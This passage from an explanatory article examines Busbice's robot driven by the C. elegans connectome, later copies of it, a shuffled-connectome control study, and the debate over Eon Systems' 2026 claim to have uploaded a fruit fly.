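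Training the groups in opposite directions guards against a lucky match. A simulation that always moves towards warmth, whatever worm it is based on, would match the group trained to seek warmth but not the group trained to avoid it. Busbice's program would fail in the same way, because it loads the same published table for every worm.

The scan is the main obstacle to running the test. According to an essay in Asterisk, electron microscopy works only on sliced tissue, so it cannot measure the strength of a synapse. Electrodes can measure the electrical behaviour of living neurons, but only about three at once. In 2025, the essay still described simulating the worm as an open problem. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes an announcement a year later in which the company Eon Systems used the word "uploaded" for a fly brain.

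One could reply to Kaufman that copying a typical worm may be enough, whatever any individual had learned, because worms have very similar wiring. This would make his fifth step unnecessary. It would not settle whether the program works like a worm's nervous system, and the objections on that point were mostly biological.

### The missing biology and the wheels

The most detailed objections came from readers' comments. Under mikejuk's Slashdot post, one commenter objected that Busbice's neurons fired, whereas the worm's use graded signals. The commenter also asked how Busbice had chosen the firing threshold, and counted that choice as programming. The commenter found it "kinda cool" that the wiring seemed to produce some basic responses, but thought it was hard to know how much that meant because the robot had wheels instead of muscles.

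On MetaFilter, a commenter called Schismatic, who claimed to work on mapping fly connectomes, challenged the robot's best result, its reversal at the wall. Schismatic wrote that the worm's main neuron for detecting an obstacle connects directly to the one for moving backward, and added, "You don't need 300 neurons for that, you need 2". Motor neurons would add a few more. If so, the reversal is evidence that one short path in the map does roughly what biologists already thought it did. It reveals little about the other neurons, or about whether the whole network works as it does in the animal.

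Schismatic was apparently also wrong to predict in the comment that such a simple network would fall silent without stimulation, since Busbice reported one running for 24 hours. The concern behind the prediction was that a resting worm's nervous system maintains an internal state, which changes how the animal responds. Busbice did not show that his network's continued activity maintained such a state.

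A reader in the LessWrong thread *LINK: Nematode brain uploaded with success* compared the robot to a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple machine with sensors wired more or less directly to its motors, which can look as if it is chasing or avoiding things. The reader bet that with the right connections you could "make a car out of a toaster oven controller". The comparison is relevant because Busbice chose which neurons his sensors would stimulate, and those choices may explain much of the robot's behavior.

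None of these commenters was a named worm biologist, and no *C. elegans* biologist from outside OpenWorm appears by name on either side in the press coverage. The record therefore doesn't show that worm scientists collectively rejected the upload claim. Apart from Schmidhuber, the experts in New Scientist's feature were Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, and John Long, a roboticist and neuroscientist at Vassar College. Shanahan called the robot "very cool" and said he would not have guessed it would work with so little tuning.

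Markert, a *C. elegans* neurobiologist, later wrote about the robot as an admirer. In his 2018 essay *Ghost in the Shell*, he conceded that even with the connectome, biologists still had little idea how the worm's nervous system operates as a whole. But he wrote that Busbice's robot is what "gets me up in the morning".

Busbice himself accepted most of the biological points. In *Details of C Elegans Neurorobotics* (2022), under the heading "What this experiment IS NOT", he listed what he had left out:

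- neuropeptides, receptors and other activity inside cells
- the differences between chemical synapses and gap junctions, and between neurotransmitters, beyond whether they excite or inhibit
- the various ion channels of neurons and muscles
- differences in timing from one neuron to another
- the positions and lengths of neurons, some of which run the whole length of the body.

Busbice concluded, "This experiment is purely Connectomics!" He had meant to test only the wiring, so he saw the omissions as part of the design.

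This is a fair answer to the objection that he left things out. If a model without neuropeptides backs away from a wall as a worm does, then neuropeptides are not needed for that much of the behaviour. The answer is weaker where Busbice replaced the biology with something else. For instance, he replaced graded signals with neurons that all fire at the same threshold, and that rule may have produced some of the behaviour he credited to the wiring.

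His list doesn't mention the wheels or the inability to learn. The worm's circuits evolved to send waves along a flexible body, so the robot's movements depended on the rule Busbice used to turn muscle totals into wheel speeds. An experiment on fixed wiring didn't need to include learning, but an upload would. His defence therefore defends his own claim against Kaufman's argument but doesn't support the press's claim. But in the same post, Busbice blurred the difference between the two claims by remarking how rare it is to be able to do a "whole organism simulation".

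He also suggested why the missing detail might not matter much. He wrote that small changes in individual neurons are insignificant by the time they reach the muscles, because the muscle output averages them out over time. If he is right, that helps explain how such a crude model could produce steady behaviour. But the same averaging would hide small errors in the synapse counts, so the robot's behaviour would be weaker evidence that the counts are right.

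## Later robots and the question of what the wiring contributes, 2015–2026

Busbice's design was easy to copy, and over the next decade several people rebuilt it on cheaper machines. One group of physicists also recorded every neuron while their robot ran. In 2023 they published the results of shuffling the wiring, the test Busbice had not reported.

### Cheaper copies

Busbice helped write the best-known copy. It ran on the GoPiGo, a small two-wheeled robot kit that carries a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The whole network ran as one Python program on the robot, whereas the LEGO version had needed a laptop running 300 programs. The GoPiGo had a sonar but no microphone, so something other than sound had to start it moving. According to *Simulate a Worm Brain*, a page by the kit's maker, Dexter Industries, the program stimulates the food neurons whenever there is no other sensory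 input. When the sonar detects an object within 25 cm, the program stimulates the nose-touch neurons.

A GoPiGo drives around an empty room because Busbice's program constantly signals "food" to the network, although the robot looks as if it is exploring of its own accord. Modular Robotics' *Worm Brain Simulator*, a teaching page, describes a "timing mechanism" that activates the food neurons to move the robot forward. It also stresses that no programming stops the robot or makes it change direction. Both statements can be true, since the program supplies the stimulus but the network still has to turn it into forward driving, and it could have produced spinning or no movement instead.

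Nathan Griffith, an astrophysicist, made an even smaller version called Nematoduino. He compressed the connectome into 8 kilobytes so it would run on an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist's circuit board. He also changed what makes the robot reverse. Griffith plotted the activity of the simulated motor neurons during food stimulation and nose touch, and looked for neurons that distinguished the two. In his later version, the robot's reversal is triggered by the average activity of the A-type motor neurons, which drive backward crawling in the worm.

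Griffith had found that the A-type neurons responded more strongly to nose touch than the B-type neurons for forward crawling did. This is slight evidence that the wiring contributes to the behaviour, since the signal from the nose reached the appropriate class of motor neuron without anyone directing it there. The reversal is less informative than in Busbice's robot, because Griffith wrote the rule that turns A-type activity into backward driving.

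Busbice, meanwhile, was losing interest in copying animals. In his 2016 essay on artificial connectomes, he complained that an animal's wiring comes with unwanted behaviour that he could not remove, and gave the example of a robot puppy that bites. Unlike the LEGO robot, the networks he built from scratch could learn. If a neuron fired often enough, the program strengthened its connections and, with still more activity, added a connection to a nearby neuron. Each firing also raised the neuron's threshold slightly, to imitate fatigue. He reported that one design, loosely modelled on the layers of the human cortex, worked "very well" at recognising numbers on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, but he gave no scores. In 2022 he was still promoting this approach as "connectomic AI".

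Others kept the worm's map and trained its weights. *Training a neural model using the C. elegans connectome* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best-scoring candidates, to adjust the weights so that a simulated agent could perform simple exploration tasks. Such an agent can show what the worm's layout is able to learn, but not whether the original synapse counts were any good, because the training has changed them.

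### Recording every neuron in the robot

Valencia Urbina, Cannas and Gleiser, three physicists in Argentina, made the most careful study of Busbice's design. They posted a preprint in 2020 and published the final version in 2023 as *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*. They used a GoPiGo and a similar vehicle of their own, each with a laser distance sensor that stimulated the avoidance neurons when an obstacle came within 30 cm. The robots roamed a room with randomly placed obstacles for 15 or 20 minutes at a time, while the program recorded the state of every neuron and each robot's movements once a second.

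Their neuron rule is close to Busbice's. If *S*ᵢ(*t*) is the running total of neuron *i* at step *t*, then

*S*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *S*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ Θ[*S*ⱼ(*t*) − *h*] if *S*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *h* is the threshold. The function Θ equals 1 when neuron *j* is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only firing neurons send anything. All neurons update together, and their totals no longer expire after 200 milliseconds, so the model doesn't depend on how fast a laptop delivers messages, as the LEGO robot did.

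The study also partly answers the complaint that Busbice had to choose a threshold. Valencia Urbina and colleagues set theirs at 30 and found the same general behaviour with any value from 10 to 100. Most neurons fired at every step when the threshold was too low, and almost none did when it was too high. Busbice's value of 15 falls inside the workable range, so his result probably did not depend on a lucky choice.

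They then compared the robot's neurons with recordings from living worms. In 2015 Kato and colleagues had used fluorescent calcium signals to follow about 100 neurons at once, and found groups that were active in step with each other and with the worm's movements. The robot had such groups too. Its neurons formed three clusters, which oscillated at about 0.165, 0.332 and 0.496 cycles per second.

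These frequencies probably reflect the program more than the biology of worms. They are very close to one cycle every six, three and two steps, and two steps is the shortest possible cycle because a neuron that fires must spend the next step at zero. The grouping is more interesting than the speeds because every model neuron follows the same rule and only the connections differ. Some of the faster rhythms were also nested within the slower ones, a pattern Kaplan and colleagues had found in worms in 2020, even in worms that could not move.

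The robot resembles the worm less closely when individual neurons are matched to movements. In each cluster, the physicists identified the neurons at the two extremes of the main pattern of activity. When DA7, VA11 or VA8 fired, the robot was more likely than usual to be driving forward. When VD7, VD6 or AVAL fired, it was more likely to be backing up. They note that neurons for opposite movements also sit at opposite extremes in worms. AVAL is a good match, because it promotes backward crawling in the animal. But DA7, VA11 and VA8 are A-type motor neurons, which also drive backward crawling in worms.

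The wheels are probably the reason. A-type neurons excite muscles and so drive the wheels forward, while VD neurons release GABA, which lowers the muscle totals. The LEGO robot likely reversed in the same way.

### The shuffled connectome

None of this shows that the worm's particular wiring is needed. Showing that would require comparing it with shuffled connections in the same robot. The 2020 preprint by Valencia Urbina and colleagues did not include this comparison, but the 2023 version does.

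Shuffling changed only which neurons were connected to each other. Each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing links, and the network kept the same weights. The clusters disappeared, and Valencia Urbina and colleagues write that in every case "the emergent actions of the robot are lost".

The comparison with shuffled networks is the best evidence so far that the worm's wiring contributed something to the robot's behaviour. It counts against the suspicion that any network full of loops would stop, reverse and turn at a wall. But the article reports the comparison thinly. It does not give the number of shuffled networks or count collisions, and it refers readers to a video for the lost behaviour.

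Even a well-documented result would not show which feature of the wiring matters. The worm's network runs broadly from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, and its left and right sides largely mirror each other. All the links from a GABA neuron are negative. A thorough shuffle can destroy all these features at once. If it also scatters the links from motor neurons to muscles, the wheels may receive little useful output whatever the rest of the network does. A gentler test would shuffle only the links among interneurons and keep the sign of each neuron's outgoing links. If the robot still avoided walls, its behaviour would depend on the general layout of the nervous system and not on the detailed map.

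A few of Busbice's artificial networks responded differently to different inputs, which also suggests that the detailed map may not be essential. Both results could be right if workable networks are rare but the worm's is not the only one.

*Connectome-Driven Embodied Robotics*, a later project page by a researcher at the same laboratory, describes plans to control a six-legged robot with wiring from a fruit fly. The idea is that a connectome might work as a "biologically pre-trained" network and need less artificial training.

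### A fruit fly "uploaded" in 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. It released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a display of the fly's active brain cells. Its chief executive announced the result on X on 8 March. Andregg (2026) wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal."

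Andregg credited the success to four things: the map of connections, weights based on synapse counts, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Apart from the leak, this is the method Busbice used in 2013, applied to more than 400 times as many neurons. There was also a personal link, since Andregg thanked OpenWorm and Stephen Larson among the company's advisers. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain how it was measured. He also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, so it would fail Kaufman's learning test.

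Two days later, Eon Systems published a more cautious account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain model and read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them controlled steering and another controlled forward speed.

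Separate controllers, not the brain model, moved the legs. Other researchers had already trained the controllers to imitate real flies, and they turned a command such as "go forward" into steps. Eon Systems compared this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. In its post, the company described the visual activity in the display as "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little effect on behaviour, and acknowledged choosing some links between brain and body by hand. It also warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

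Critics thought these admissions refuted the headline. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. Its strongest argument is that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. Andregg replied to criticism of this kind by telling The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and has levels. The essay answers that, by that standard, the published brain model Eon started from would already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring.

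Some of the objections came from people close to Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who said he had privately advised the company not to declare an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for clear definitions and agreed tests for such claims.

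Journalists called the LEGO robot an "upload" in 2014, though Busbice's own claim was narrower. In 2026 the chief executive of the company that built the fly used the word himself, and his engineers added the caveats. The fly had a much better brain model. Shiu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that their model could predict which neurons respond to particular tastes and touches, and nobody had shown anything comparable for Busbice's program. But the LEGO robot was in one respect a cleaner demonstration of what wiring can do, because it had no controller that could already back away from a wall.

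### The digital sphinx

Bing Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington had been preparing an experiment directly relevant to Eon's claim, and rushed it out as a preprint about two weeks after the announcement. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. The journal eLife published the paper with reviews in August.

They simulated the worm's 302 neurons with graded signals and, like Busbice, took the connection weights from synapse counts and the signs from neurotransmitters. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The program mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else.

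The worm network and its inputs stayed fixed during training. Only a second, artificial network learned. It received the activity of the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained it by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program rewards a network for getting closer to a goal, in this case matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

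The model walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The simulated worm neurons produced rhythmic activity largely because the moving legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. Brunton and colleagues also deny that the model is an emulation, since its parts have lost their biological meaning.

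It also claims that a randomly connected network would have done "equally well" in place of the worm's. There is good reason to expect this. In reservoir computing, engineers feed signals into a fixed random network and train only the part that reads its output. But the team did not run the comparison. One of eLife's reviewers asked for it, suggesting a random network, a shuffled connectome or a simpler system. The same reviewer warned that without such controls the paper risked the kind of unrigorous sensationalism it was criticising.

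The other two reviewers doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves and flies walk with a rhythmic gait, so the trained network might have been using a real rhythm-generating circuit in the worm. One of them also asked how the researchers would have known that their model was bad if they had not built it to be absurd. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good without showing whether the brain model was right. eLife's editors judged the evidence for the main point "solid" but asked for more analysis.

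Busbice's robot is less open to this criticism because he trained nothing. Its wheels ran on a simple, fixed sum of muscle totals, which could not learn to correct for a bad network. This probably explains why shuffling the connectome ruined the Argentine robot's behaviour, while Brunton and colleagues expect a random network to work in the sphinx, whose trained part could learn to read it. Busbice did adjust the robot by hand, but this gave him far less room to fit the behaviour than reinforcement learning offers. His task was also much easier, since backing away from a wall takes two motors and walking like a fly takes 42 coordinated actuators.

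### Worm simulation in 2025 and 2026

A better model of the worm needs a body that crawls and an interface based partly on biology. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) describes one recent attempt, modWorm, as a set of exchangeable modules. The basic version simulates 279 neurons with graded signals. Their output changes calcium levels in model muscles, the muscles bend a two-dimensional body in a fluid, and the bending feeds back to the neurons. The researchers did not fit this version to any particular behaviour.

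It nevertheless crawled forward or backward when they stimulated neurons known to promote those movements. In another test, they applied a travelling wave of force to the body. With the force alone, its postures differed from real worms' by an average of about 20 per cent. They then worked out what neural activity the force would cause and let the model nervous system turn that activity back into movement. For waves with a period of about two seconds, the difference fell to 4.6 per cent for forward crawling and 3.6 per cent for backward, within the range found in living worms.

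Kim and colleagues also removed neurons from the model and reproduced the results of published ablation experiments on touch. Busbice had mentioned a comparison of this kind but never described it. The result partly answers the reviewer's question about the sphinx, because a model that only looks right from outside would not necessarily fail as the animal does when it loses the same neuron. Still, the wiring leaves many decisions to the modeller. The team counted more than 50,000 possible combinations of assumptions about the neurons, muscles and body.

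The Transmitter reported in August 2025 that models of neural activity based on the wiring diagram had borne little resemblance to the activity researchers measured in living worms. A new preprint had found that most features of the anatomical network do not carry over to the functional network, which describes how neurons influence each other.

OpenWorm is still active but has not produced the complete virtual worm it set out to build. According to Kim and colleagues, it has made useful separate tools for simulating neurons and fluids but has not joined them into one framework. The project also has a new robot, which looks far more like a worm than Busbice's vehicle did. OpenWorm's *C. elegans robot* describes a chain of segments with small motors that imitate muscle contractions. The robot plays back a recorded simulation of the worm's nerves and muscles, so its nervous system does not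 respond live to a wall as Busbice's did. The project intends it mainly for education, possibly as a kit for schools.

Edward Boyden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Konrad Körding of the University of Pennsylvania wrote in The Transmitter in October 2025 that existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and neural activity are hard to combine because they come from different animals. They propose to activate neurons one at a time with light in a living worm while recording how all the others respond. This would show how strongly each neuron affects the rest, and in which direction. Modellers now have to guess both, and Busbice had only synapse counts and a rule about GABA to go on. Researchers would then preserve the same worm, enlarge its tissue with a swelling gel, and map its connections and molecules under a microscope. To test the resulting model, they could disable an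 ion channel in the simulation and compare its behaviour with that of a living worm carrying the same defect.
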